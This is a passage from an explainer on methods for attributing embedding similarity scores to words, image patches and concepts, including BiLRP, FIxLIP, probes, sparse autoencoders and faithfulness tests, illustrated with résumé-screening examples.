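where ⊗ means "multiply every entry of one list by every entry of the other". In the two-word example, the résumé's first coordinate is 1.5, of which "welder" supplied 1 and "fabricator" 0.5. Its second coordinate, 0.87, came entirely from "fabricator". The advert has 1 in its first coordinate, from "welder", and 0 in its second. So "welder"–"welder" gets 1 × 1 = 1, and "fabricator"–"welder" gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.5, as before.

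On a nonlinear encoder, the two methods can disagree. Integrated Jacobians average over blends of the input and a blank, while BiLRP uses only the actual input and rules that researchers designed for each type of layer. One setting in these rules, γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Eberle and colleagues found that a small positive γ matched the known answers in a toy task better than zero did. They also proved that the entries sum exactly to the score in one common type of network if its layers have no biases (added constants).

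Transformers need extra rules for assigning credit, so *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) treats the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, as fixed numbers. This keeps the total credit closer to the similarity score, though biases still absorb some of it. It could undervalue a word whose main effect is to redirect attention.

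Researchers tested BiLRP on an encoder they had trained to count the nouns two sentences share, so they knew which pairs should get credit. BiLRP's tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for a simpler gradient method and 0.67 for multiplying the token vectors together. This is decent evidence, but counting shared nouns is much simpler than judging whether a résumé fits a job.

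### Hiding parts of the input

Computing gradients requires access to the encoder's internals. If the encoder is on someone else's server, an investigator can still hide parts of an input and see how the score changes. But hiding one word at a time can mislead. If a résumé says both "welder" and "welding", deleting either may barely change the score because the other remains. Most methods therefore hide many random combinations of words, called masks.

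Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, apply this idea to one input while the other stays fixed:

1. Embed the fixed input once.
2. Make about 1,000 copies of the other input, each with random parts hidden, and embed them.
3. Compute each copy's cosine distance to the fixed input, and rank the copies by it.
4. Keep the 10% of masks with the smallest distances and the 10% with the largest, and discard the rest.
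5. Add up the masks from one group and subtract those from the other. The result is a map of which parts bring the two inputs together and which push them apart.

The method ranks the masks because the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, too little to serve directly as weights. It produces a first-order map, which can highlight a bee's wings as fly-like but can't show which part of the fly they matched.

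The test results were mixed. When Meijer and Bos compared an image of a bee with one of a fly, deleting the 11% of pixels that the map marked as most un-fly-like cut the distance by 70%, as it should. But deleting the pixels marked as most fly-like changed the distance by less than 2%, about the same as deleting pixels at random. They explain that the model had already identified the bee with high confidence, so there was little fly-likeness to lose. When they compared two bee images and deleted the shared features first, the distance rose almost to its maximum once about 15% of pixels were gone, while random deletion had little effect until more than half were gone.

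Small amounts of noise in the image barely changed the maps. Randomly shuffling the model's weights, layer after layer, destroyed them. This is a good sign, because a map that stayed the same would have little to do with the model. However, shuffling only one layer sometimes left the map nearly intact, with a correlation of up to 0.92, and Meijer and Bos say they don't fully understand why. These tests also used a classifier's 1,000 class scores instead of an ordinary embedding.

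The explanation also depends on the method's settings. In one comparison of an image of a car with the caption "a bicycle", masks that left at most 10% of the image visible highlighted the wheels, while masks that left more visible highlighted the car's body. Both maps are plausible, so someone who saw only one would have an incomplete explanation of the score.

### Treating the pieces as players in a game

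Baniecki and colleagues use masks to credit pairs. Their method, FIxLIP, treats every caption token and image patch as a player in a cooperative game, where the payoff is the similarity score when only some players are visible. It then looks for the numbers that best predict the score for any set M of visible players:

score(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

Here e₀ is a constant, each eᵢ is the credit for one visible piece, and each eᵢⱼ is the credit for two pieces that are visible together. In the two-word example, hiding words and recording the scores would give 1 for "welder"–"welder", 0.5 for "fabricator"–"welder" and zero for everything else. So this method can recover the same matrix without gradients, at least in this simple case.

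Heavily masked images and captions may be unlike anything in the encoder's training data, so its scores for them may mean little. FIxLIP addresses this with a setting p, the probability that each piece stays visible. At p = 0.7, most pieces usually remain. Shapley values have no such setting, so FIxLIP uses the related weighted Banzhaf interaction index.

Masking the two inputs independently also reduces computation. Each encoder processes only its own input, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions take 2,000 encoder runs but can be paired to produce a million scores. Baniecki and colleagues found that this made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole process about five times faster. The same method should work for pairs of texts, as long as the system embeds them separately.

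The number of pairs is still a problem. 196 patches and 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs FIxLIP first selects the most important pieces and computes only the pairs among those. Its accuracy also fell as the number of pieces grew. A one-page résumé and a job advert could easily have hundreds of tokens each.

FIxLIP and Moeller and colleagues' integrated-Jacobian method each did better on a different test. When Baniecki and colleagues removed pieces in order of importance, FIxLIP predicted the effect on the score much better. They suggest this is because it also credits single pieces and pairs within the same input. FIxLIP probably also has some advantage in this test because it learns from the scores of masked inputs. In the test with four pictures and four named objects, the integrated-Jacobian method scored 0.92 and FIxLIP 0.85.

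Other researchers have started to apply FIxLIP in medicine. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) uses it on an encoder for biomedical images and text.

### Cost, access and guarantees

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Credits pairs? | Do the credits sum to the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians, exact | Gradients, and the ability to retrain the encoder | Retraining, then backward passes for every coordinate and step | Yes | Yes, up to a measurable error, but for the adjusted model |
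| Integrated Jacobians, approximate | Gradients | Backward passes for every coordinate and step | Yes | Only if the reference terms are near zero or cancel |
| BiLRP | Internals, with a rule for each type of layer | One backward pass for every coordinate of each input | Yes | Exactly in some networks without biases, roughly in transformers |
| Distance Explainer | Outputs only | About 1,000 encoder runs, sometimes 5,000 | No | No |
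| FIxLIP | Outputs only | Thousands of encoder runs and up to about two million scores | Yes | Approximately, as a best fit |

A backward pass traces one output back through the network. For embeddings with 768 numbers, BiLRP needs 1,536 backward passes per pair of texts. This took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes on a single graphics processor. Google's 3,072-number embeddings would take about eight minutes at the same speed, and a larger model would be slower. Integrated Jacobians repeat the work at each step, although a processor can run many steps at once.

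That is fast enough to investigate a complaint but too slow to explain every result of every search. Eberle and colleagues saved time by compressing their model's output to 100 numbers before explaining it. BiLRP can also reuse its computations for a text that appears again, so a recruiter comparing one advert with 500 résumés would need to process the advert only once.

Access to the model could well determine which methods are usable before cost becomes a factor. ManpowerGroup retrained its own encoder, so it can presumably compute gradients. GovTech gets its embeddings from OpenAI's encoder, so it would be limited to masking. An outsider who sees only a ranked list of candidates has neither embeddings nor scores, and so could not use any of these methods without further help.

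Even when a method guarantees that the credits sum to the score, they may not reflect how the model produced it, because many different tables of credits have the same total. Opitz and colleagues warn that no attribution method is guaranteed to be faithful.

### What the methods have revealed about encoders

Similarity scores can come partly from matches that nobody intended. Eberle and colleagues studied an image network that gave high similarity to different frames of the same video. Part of the similarity came from a small red object in the grass in a clip of a golfer, and from the corner flag in a clip of a footballer. When they compared pages of old astronomical tables, the network matched table borders as well as digits. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses BiLRP to study the same kind of problem, where a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Baniecki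 and colleagues found a case where the strongest link was between the word "doll" in a caption and a part of the image containing the word "dollar".

Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models often connect words to the right objects. For OpenAI's model, the patch with the most credit was inside the named object's outline in 79% of cases on a standard set of everyday photographs, compared with 55% for the best competing method on the same model. The models also lower a pair's score for mismatches. When a caption named two objects in the photograph, the credit between one object's name and the other object was negative in 66% of cases. About half of the clear failures involved things that usually appear together, such as bathroom fittings. This test can't determine whether a failure came from the encoder or the attribution method.

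Text encoders seem to rely heavily on matching words. Vasileiou and Eberle found that in encoders not trained for similarity, identical tokens often contributed heavily to the score, including the German article "eine" and the marker that ends each text. In some cases, "two" and "three" also counted as a match. For biomedical sentences, pairs like "leukemia" and "leukemia" accounted for much of the high similarity in two of the three encoders they tested. Relying on such matches works when two sentences mean the same thing, but all three encoders were much worse at recognising dissimilar sentences.

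A short list of highlighted words may not explain a score. Möller and colleagues ranked token pairs by the size of their credit and found that the top 5% summed to 77% of the score on average. But the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so for many sentence pairs the total was far from the score. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when they included at least 78% of the token pairs. A recruiter who sees only the three strongest matches between a résumé and an advert could easily miss many small credits that cancel them out.

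Negation is a known weakness. An encoder that mostly matches words will tend to give "holds a forklift licence" and "holds no forklift licence" similar scores against the same advert. Opitz and colleagues say that several studies support this concern. In one from 2024, researchers asked retrieval models to rank documents that differed only by a negation, and most models did no better than chance. But the encoder that linked "not … good" to "bad" got that example right, and in another example from Möller and colleagues, "poorly" correctly reduced the similarity score.

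These studies date from 2023 and 2024, before encoders such as Gemini Embedding 2, so newer models may do better. A deployer can check its own system without an attribution method by scoring pairs of sentences like the two about forklifts.

If the scores are too close, attribution can help explain why, but a table of word pairs represents negation poorly. Whether "not good" matches "bad" depends on all three words together. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP have to split that joint effect between the pairs "not"–"bad" and "good"–"bad". FIxLIP can also credit the pair "not"–"good" within one text, but it is still limited to pairs. Baniecki and colleagues list larger groups as future work, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size.

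## Which concepts in an embedding drove the decision?

Assigning credit to words or image patches shows which of them contributed to a match, but many questions concern properties that no single word contains. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a ranking depended on gender, which a first name, a sports club and a career break could each partly reveal. Concept-based methods look for such properties in the embedding itself.

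An embedding can contain a concept, meaning that someone could predict the concept from the numbers, even if the decision didn't use it. Suppose the first coordinate of a résumé's embedding measures welding experience and the second shows whether the résumé is in French. Anyone could read the language off the second coordinate without error. But if the advert's embedding is (1, 0), the dot product multiplies that coordinate by zero, so language has no effect on the score.

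### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from embeddings. They collect inputs with known labels, embed them, and fit

p = σ(w · e + b)

A moderation filter might use this formula too, but here researchers use it to find out what the embedding contains. For a property with many possible values, such as years of experience, they usually use ŷ = w · e + b, with weights that minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖², where the constant λ discourages large weights. In both cases, they measure accuracy on inputs kept out of training.

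A concept activation vector is a concept direction computed from examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes two ways to get one. Both need a set of inputs that clearly show the concept and a set of random inputs. One method trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weights w as the direction. The other takes the difference between the averages:

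v = (average embedding of the concept examples) − (average embedding of the random examples)

A decision's sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which the score changes as the embedding moves along v. If the score is the embedding's dot product with an advert q, and v has length one, the sensitivity is q · v.

The direction depends on the random comparison examples as well as on the concept. Suppose welders' résumés average (0.8, 0.6). If the comparison résumés average (0.2, 0.6), the direction is (1, 0) after scaling to length one. If they average (0.8, 0), it is (0, 1). For an advert at (1, 0), the sensitivity to "welding" is then 1 with the first comparison group and 0 with the second. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept activation vectors* that the choice of comparison examples is rather arbitrary and that earlier work largely overlooked its influence.

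### What a successful probe doesn't show

In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that if a probe predicts a property well, the embedding must contain that knowledge. They trained models to predict all of a word's properties from its embedding in the language model BERT, using three datasets in which people had listed or rated the properties of things, such as "bird" for "raven".

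For the McRae and Buchanan datasets, the evaluation compared the ten highest-scoring predictions with the listed properties using the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of listed properties that the model found. The Binder dataset has ratings instead of lists, so the evaluation used rank correlation. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

| What the model had to predict | McRae (541 nouns) | Buchanan (4,436 words) | Binder (534 words) |
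|---|---|---|---|
| Real properties, from BERT embeddings | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real properties, from those same properties | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Randomly reassigned properties, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in word length, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second row gives a ceiling, because its input contains exactly the information to predict, yet its F1 score on McRae is only 0.27. BERT's 0.25 is close to that, so the result may depend more on the dataset and the method than on what BERT encodes. In the third row, each word kept its number of properties but received random ones. BERT can't encode these random properties, but the model still predicted them much better than it predicted random numbers.

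For the fourth row, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced every rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the property, so "sun" and "bright" got 3. On Binder, the model predicted these numbers almost as well as it predicted the human ratings. They suggest this is because so many properties tie for the same rank. In another test, they gave the McRae nouns random categories, so that a raven could be a fruit or a building, and the F1 score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

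Their explanation is that these models pick up geometric similarity, meaning which words are close to which. If "raven" is near "crow", a model can give "raven" the properties of "crow" even if the embedding has no separate representation of feathers. When they measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours the predictions preserved, the nonsense no longer did so well. On Binder, the real ratings scored 0.56 and the word lengths 0.30.

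These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. Real properties scored far higher than randomly reassigned ones, so the embeddings contain some relevant information. The random categories changed only some of the 13 or so properties each noun has on average, which could explain the small drop. The study also used single words from BERT's input layer, and a probe for one property of a whole résumé may behave differently. But a probe's accuracy means little without a ceiling and a nonsense control measured the same way.

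A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property. Earlier researchers had predicted the locations of places from the internal vectors of Llama 2, a language model, and took this as evidence that the model represents the world. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same kind of probe on averages of older word vectors, which ignore context. These predicted 50–59% of the variation in coordinates, compared with 87% for Llama 2. Spelling was one clue to location, since places further east had vectors closer to those of British forms such as "learnt". When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of training, every representation predicted its coordinates less accurately than guessing the average.

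A probe for nationality on résumé embeddings might likewise rely on spelling. That result wouldn't show that the encoder represents nationality itself, but an auditor should still care about it, since a ranking could disadvantage people through their spelling too.

Even if the model does encode the concept, the decision may not use it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a particular microscope-lens artefact, then audited it on photographs where the artefact appeared mainly alongside melanoma. The classifier couldn't have learned to rely on an artefact it had never seen, but a linear probe gave the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, and this figure rose as the artefact's link with melanoma in the audit data got stronger.

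Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artefact. In a simulation with known answers, its error in the last layer before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives, on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON also reports how much variation none of the listed concepts explains, which is useful because no auditor can list every concept. However, it still describes what a layer contains, and a similarity score can be unaffected by a large part of an embedding's variation.

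### Removing or replacing a concept

A more direct approach is to change the concept and see what happens to the decision. If v has length one, the following subtracts everything that lies along it:

e′ = e − (e · v)v

The dot product with the advert then falls by

q · e − q · e′ = (e · v)(q · v)

e · v is how much of the concept the résumé's embedding contains, and q · v is how much weight the advert's embedding gives that concept. A good probe is evidence only about e · v. In the French example, e · v can be large while q · v is zero, so removing the concept doesn't change the score. If welding lies along the first axis, with résumé A at (0.8, 0.6) and the advert at (0.6, 0.8), welding contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the score. Removing it lowers A's score from 0.96 to 0.48, below the threshold of 0.9. For a classifier, the weights w replace q, and the formula gives the change in w · e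 + b.

Replacing a concept can be even more informative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement would probably have failed if they had been wrong about what the feature did.

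The main difficulty is that removing one concept can remove part of another. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed 1,036 concept directions in language models. In one model, the directions for warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.943. Directions this similar were still reliably distinguishable, but removing the warmth component from a vector pointing purely along empathy would leave only a third of its length.

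*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a well-known example from word embeddings, where "programmer" − "man" + "woman" gives a vector close to "homemaker". The gender direction also carries some information about occupation. An auditor who removed "gender" from résumé embeddings might therefore change the ranking by removing information about occupation, and wrongly attribute the change to gender.

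Rotating the space leaves the overlap between directions unchanged. *ConceptBasis* (2026) reduces it by merging synonyms, dropping near-duplicates and training the remaining directions to be close to perpendicular, so removing one concept affects the others less. But if two concepts usually occur together, someone still has to decide which direction should include the part they share.

### Learning the concepts from the embeddings

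Probes and concept activation vectors can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the embeddings without labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_enc e + b_enc)

ê = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖h‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in h is the strength of one direction, given by the matching column of W_dec. These directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the embedding has numbers. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second term adds up the strengths, so training favours explanations that use few directions.

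In a dictionary with welding at (1, 0), French at (−0.5, 0.87) and a driving licence at (−0.5, −0.87), the embedding (0.5, 0.87) is exactly welding plus French, with strengths (1, 1, 0). Strengths of (2, 2, 1) give the same embedding, because the three directions sum to zero. The reconstruction error is the same for both, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the autoencoder should produce the first.

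Šekrst and Geld point out that nothing in the loss rewards directions that people can understand. A person or a language model names each direction afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common.

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained autoencoders on embeddings from SimLM, an encoder for text search. The embeddings came from about 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries, and each autoencoder had 32 times as many directions as an embedding has numbers. They kept only the strongest directions, between 32 and 128 per text on average, instead of penalising the total strength. A language model then named the directions. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, the strongest direction was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

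Another language model tested whether the directions had clear meanings. It was given nine passages that strongly activated a direction and one that didn't, and it picked out the odd one 85.9% of the time with 32 active directions per text and 76.4% of the time with 128. The autoencoder was easier to interpret with 32 directions but reconstructed the embeddings less accurately, missing 19% of their variation compared with 11% with 128.

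Park and colleagues then tested the explanations on people:

- Annotators saw the names and strengths of a passage's directions and had to find that passage among ten. They succeeded 94.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.
- Other tasks showed them a query, two passages and the directions for all three, and asked which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right in 90.3% to 93.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

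The passage-finding task was fairly easy, because the nine wrong passages were random and knowing the topic would often be enough to identify the right one. The ranking tasks are more relevant to explaining decisions, but the annotators could read the passages, and the main results don't include a group that worked without the directions.

The best evidence comes from cases where SimLM ranked another passage above the labelled correct answer. Someone judging by relevance alone should often get these wrong, but the annotators were right 92.1% of the time. However, the researchers counted every passage except the labelled answer as irrelevant, and some of those ranked above it may have been relevant too.

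Park and colleagues also adjusted the strengths that the annotators saw, giving less weight to directions that are active in many passages because these tend to be vague. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the encoder's own score doesn't discount those directions.

### Removing one concept from each side of a match

A list of active directions describes one embedding. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use such directions to explain the similarity between two. Their method works like this:

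1. Train a sparse autoencoder, and write each image's embedding as a sum of directions, a ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ is the strength of direction vᵢ.
2. Remove one concept from the first embedding by subtracting uᵢvᵢ, and record how far the similarity score falls.
3. Restore it, remove the same concept from the second embedding, and record that fall too.
4. Add the two falls. The sum is the concept's importance for this pair.

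Suppose two photographs of shirts have the embeddings a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.6, 0.8), with stripes along the first axis and neckline along the second. Their similarity score is the dot product, 0.96. Removing stripes from a leaves (0, 0.6), which lowers the score by 0.48, to 0.48. Removing stripes from b instead lowers it by the same amount. The importance of stripes is the sum of these two drops, 0.96. The importance of the neckline is also 0.96, by the same calculation. The two importances add up to 1.92, twice the original score.

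If the directions reconstruct both embeddings exactly, the drops in a dot-product score from removing each concept separately from a and from b add up to twice the score. Removing concept i from a lowers the score by uᵢ(vᵢ · b). Summed over all concepts, these drops equal (Σ uᵢvᵢ) · b, which is a · b. The drops from removing concepts from b also sum to a · b.

Cosine similarity breaks this rule because it divides by the length of the embedding, which changes when a concept is removed. Removing stripes from a gives (0, 0.6) and lowers its cosine with b from 0.96 to 0.8, a fall of 0.16. Removing stripes from b instead lowers the cosine to 0.6, a fall of 0.36. Stripes therefore get 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The neckline also gets 0.52, which brings the total to 1.04.

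This matters even when a system stores embeddings of length one, for which dot product and cosine normally agree. After removing a concept, an auditor has to choose whether to scale the vector back to length one, and stripes get 0.96 or 0.52 depending on that choice. Rescaling is closer to what such a system does with real inputs.

With cosine similarity, a concept that only one image contains can also have negative importance. If b were (0, 1), removing stripes from a would raise the cosine from 0.6 to 1 but leave the dot product unchanged.

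Roberts and colleagues tested the method on six image encoders: DINOv2, DINOv3, ResNet50, ConvNeXt, ViT and SigLIP. In one test, they made pairs of four-picture collages that differed in some of their pictures, then swapped the differing concepts between the two embeddings. If the directions are right, each embedding turns into the other, and the similarity score stays the same. The median difference was within 10% for cosine similarity and for nearly all comparisons by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two embeddings. They describe this as about 90% recovery.

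A swap that did nothing would also leave the score the same, so this test is weak on its own. A second test partly makes up for this. Removing two collages' shared concepts from one of their embeddings lowered the similarity in 86% to 95% of pairs, depending on the measure and on how many pictures differed.

A linear regression was also used to predict the similarity score from the importances of 1,500 concepts. R², the share of variation that the regression predicted, was 0.94 for cosine and 0.87 for Euclidean distance. An alternative based on blurring parts of the image got 0.73 and 0.82.

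A high R² is a good sign that little is missing, but it can't show that the concepts are meaningful. For a dot product with exact reconstruction, the importances always sum to twice the score, so a regression could predict the score perfectly from any dictionary, even a random one. The result also didn't hold with 2,000 concepts, where the predictions were far worse than guessing the average. The regression had probably overfitted, because it had only 2,400 training pairs for 2,000 inputs.

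Removing a concept from the embedding keeps it more realistic than masking part of the image does. In the collage test, the altered embeddings were closer to genuine ones than those of masked images were, for all six encoders. Averaging the importances over many pairs also explains a group, which could show an auditor what an advert's top-ranked candidates have in common with it.

### Missing, unstable and misnamed concepts

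Real autoencoders don't reconstruct embeddings exactly. If they miss the remainders r_a and r_b, the importances for a dot product sum to

2(a · b) − r_a · b − a · r_b

An auditor can compute the part of an embedding that the reconstruction misses, and should report it because it may be large enough to affect results. When Park and colleagues ran searches with embeddings reconstructed from 32 directions per text, a standard measure of how highly a search ranks the right passage fell from 0.411 to 0.328. Where margins are as small as those Wilson and Caliskan measured in résumé screening, the missing part could easily change who gets through.

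The dictionary depends on choices made in training. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the stability of sparse autoencoders is a concern and that the right number of concepts is hard to determine. With a dictionary of only ten concepts, removing the concept "truck" from one collage lowered its similarity to another that contained a car but no truck, presumably because cars and trucks both have wheels and windows.

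A bigger dictionary should separate such parts, but it can also make the directions respond less accurately when an image changes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found this for autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, they changed specific attributes of images and checked whether the matching directions responded as expected.

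Labels can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Someone who labels a direction from the examples that activate it most strongly may choose a property that only accompanies the real one. If every strongly activating résumé in a sample is from a welder in a shipyard, "welding" and "shipbuilding" fit equally well. Šekrst and Geld note that the usual check, which tests whether a label predicts when the direction is active, can't distinguish between such labels, so the chosen one may fail on new data. Testing the direction on résumés from welders who have never worked in a shipyard would show which label is right.

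### Putting an embedding into words

A language model can also turn an embedding directly into a sentence, without a dictionary. In *SemCSE-Multi*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) built an encoder for scientific abstracts that produces a separate embedding for each aspect of a study, such as its hypothesis or the species involved. They trained a small network to convert these embeddings into inputs for a language model, which writes out what each embedding represents.

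To check that the model was using the embedding, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. For one version of the hypothesis aspect, perplexity was 5.9 with the right embedding, 22.5 with an embedding from another abstract, and 53.9 with no embedding. So the embedding contributed a lot of information specific to its abstract.

It may not be possible to turn an ordinary encoder's embeddings back into text. In *LLM2VEC-GEN*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) trained embeddings that a language model could turn back into text, and the text was valid in over 81% of cases. "Valid" meant that another language model accepted the text as a continuation of the query, which is a weaker standard than accuracy. When they left out the part of the loss that rewards reconstruction, the figure was nearly zero, although the embeddings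 scored almost as well on a benchmark of ten ordinary tasks (67.5 compared with 67.9).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a correct description for every vector. One model describes an internal vector in English, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction. For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors captured about 60–80% of the variation in the originals. These vectors came from inside language models and were not finished embeddings, but the same questions would arise for both.

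Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a vector without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry', because the model is softening bad news". The mention of "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the vector, so the reconstruction could be just as good even if the explanation were false.

The developers' results partly support this. Deleting a true claim about the input text hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false claims close to the topic also helped more than unrelated ones, and both trends were noisy. The rate of invented details also didn't fall with training. The developers recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means.

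The describing model may also draw on the wrong source, because it can fill gaps with its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that text reconstructed from the vector was often enough to perform competitively on the tasks researchers use to evaluate such descriptions, so a good result might show only that the vector preserves much of the input.

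*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first reconstructs the source text, then has a separate model answer questions using only that text. It recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best alternative. Readers can see the text behind each answer, but the method still shows only what the vector contains, not how the vector is used.

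The best check is again to change the concept and see whether the decision changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a description suggesting that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's internal state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

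For a text encoder, an auditor can do something similar more easily, since the encoder accepts sentences. Suppose a language model describes a résumé's embedding as "welder, ten years' experience, fluent French". The auditor embeds that sentence and compares the result with the original embedding. If the two are close, the auditor deletes "fluent French", embeds the shortened sentence, and checks how much the score against the advert changes. A drop from 0.93 to 0.88 would suggest that French mattered for passing a threshold of 0.9. If the two embeddings aren't close, the auditor learns how the system treats that sentence but very little about the résumé.

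## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one describes what the model computed. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) attributes this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that researchers can test faithfulness, unlike plausibility, without human judgement.

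Whether an explanation looks sensible may have little to do with whether it is true of the model. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how far the words highlighted by explanations of three language models overlapped with the words people had marked as reasons, then compared this overlap with the explanations' results on a faithfulness test. The correlation was below 0.04 for every model. The sample could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.14, but an auditor can't infer that an explanation is faithful because it looks sensible.

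### A convincing explanation that is wrong

Researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain how an image model distinguished horses from cars. The resulting heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and they concluded that the model relied on it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such a heatmap supports that conclusion. They trained models to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In one set, 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats had a watermark. In another, half of each had one, so it gave no clue to the animal. The last set had no watermarks. This table shows how well each model separated new pictures of cats and dogs, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

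| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Only the model in the first row used the watermark to recognise dogs, and its score fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped being a clue. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of model. Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the share of attribution given to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all, produced similar maps.

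Someone who saw the heatmap for the model in the second row would probably conclude, wrongly, that it identifies dogs by their watermarks. The heatmap could still be right in a narrower sense, since a watermark can cover part of the animal and its pixels may therefore affect the output without favouring either answer. But an auditor usually wants to know what the model relies on. The five methods included integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP are based on these methods, so heatmaps for similarity scores could well have the same problem.

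### Deleting the parts that supposedly matter

One test keeps only the highlighted words, deletes the rest, and measures how much of the model's output survives:

retention = (output with highlighted words − output with empty text) / (output with full text − output with empty text)

Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. Retention is therefore 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. To judge whether that is high, they repeat the test with 50 random word sets of the same size. The highlighted words beat 46 of them, a win rate of 92%.

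Passing the test shows that the highlighted words preserve more of the output than random words do, at least when the rest of the text is deleted. But "gorgeous seductive" isn't a normal sentence, so the model may process it differently. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words with words from unrelated texts instead of deleting them, retention fell to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

They ran both versions on seven language models and four English tasks. The largest gap was for a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations from its attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than random. For long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, so an auditor can't assume that deletion makes an explanation look better. Replacement isn't neutral either, since the new words may carry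 clues of their own.

Comparing the highlighted words with random ones matters as much as the choice between deletion and replacement. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method, the highlighted words did worse than random ones under deletion. A test without that comparison could easily have missed this, because removing most of a text tends to damage the output regardless of which words are removed.

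Deletion also can't reveal that a decision was caused by something missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures, and so often classified sheep without the patch as cows. The heatmap for one of these errors highlighted the sheep, because the patch that would have changed the answer wasn't in the picture. Job applicants are often rejected for something missing too. If a résumé failed because it doesn't mention a welding certificate, no word in it can be highlighted as the reason.

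### Randomising the weights

One way to test heatmaps is to randomise the model's learned weights, which should change the heatmaps. They did change when Meijer and Bos shuffled the weights layer by layer. Passing this test shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, so a method that used them in the wrong way would also pass.

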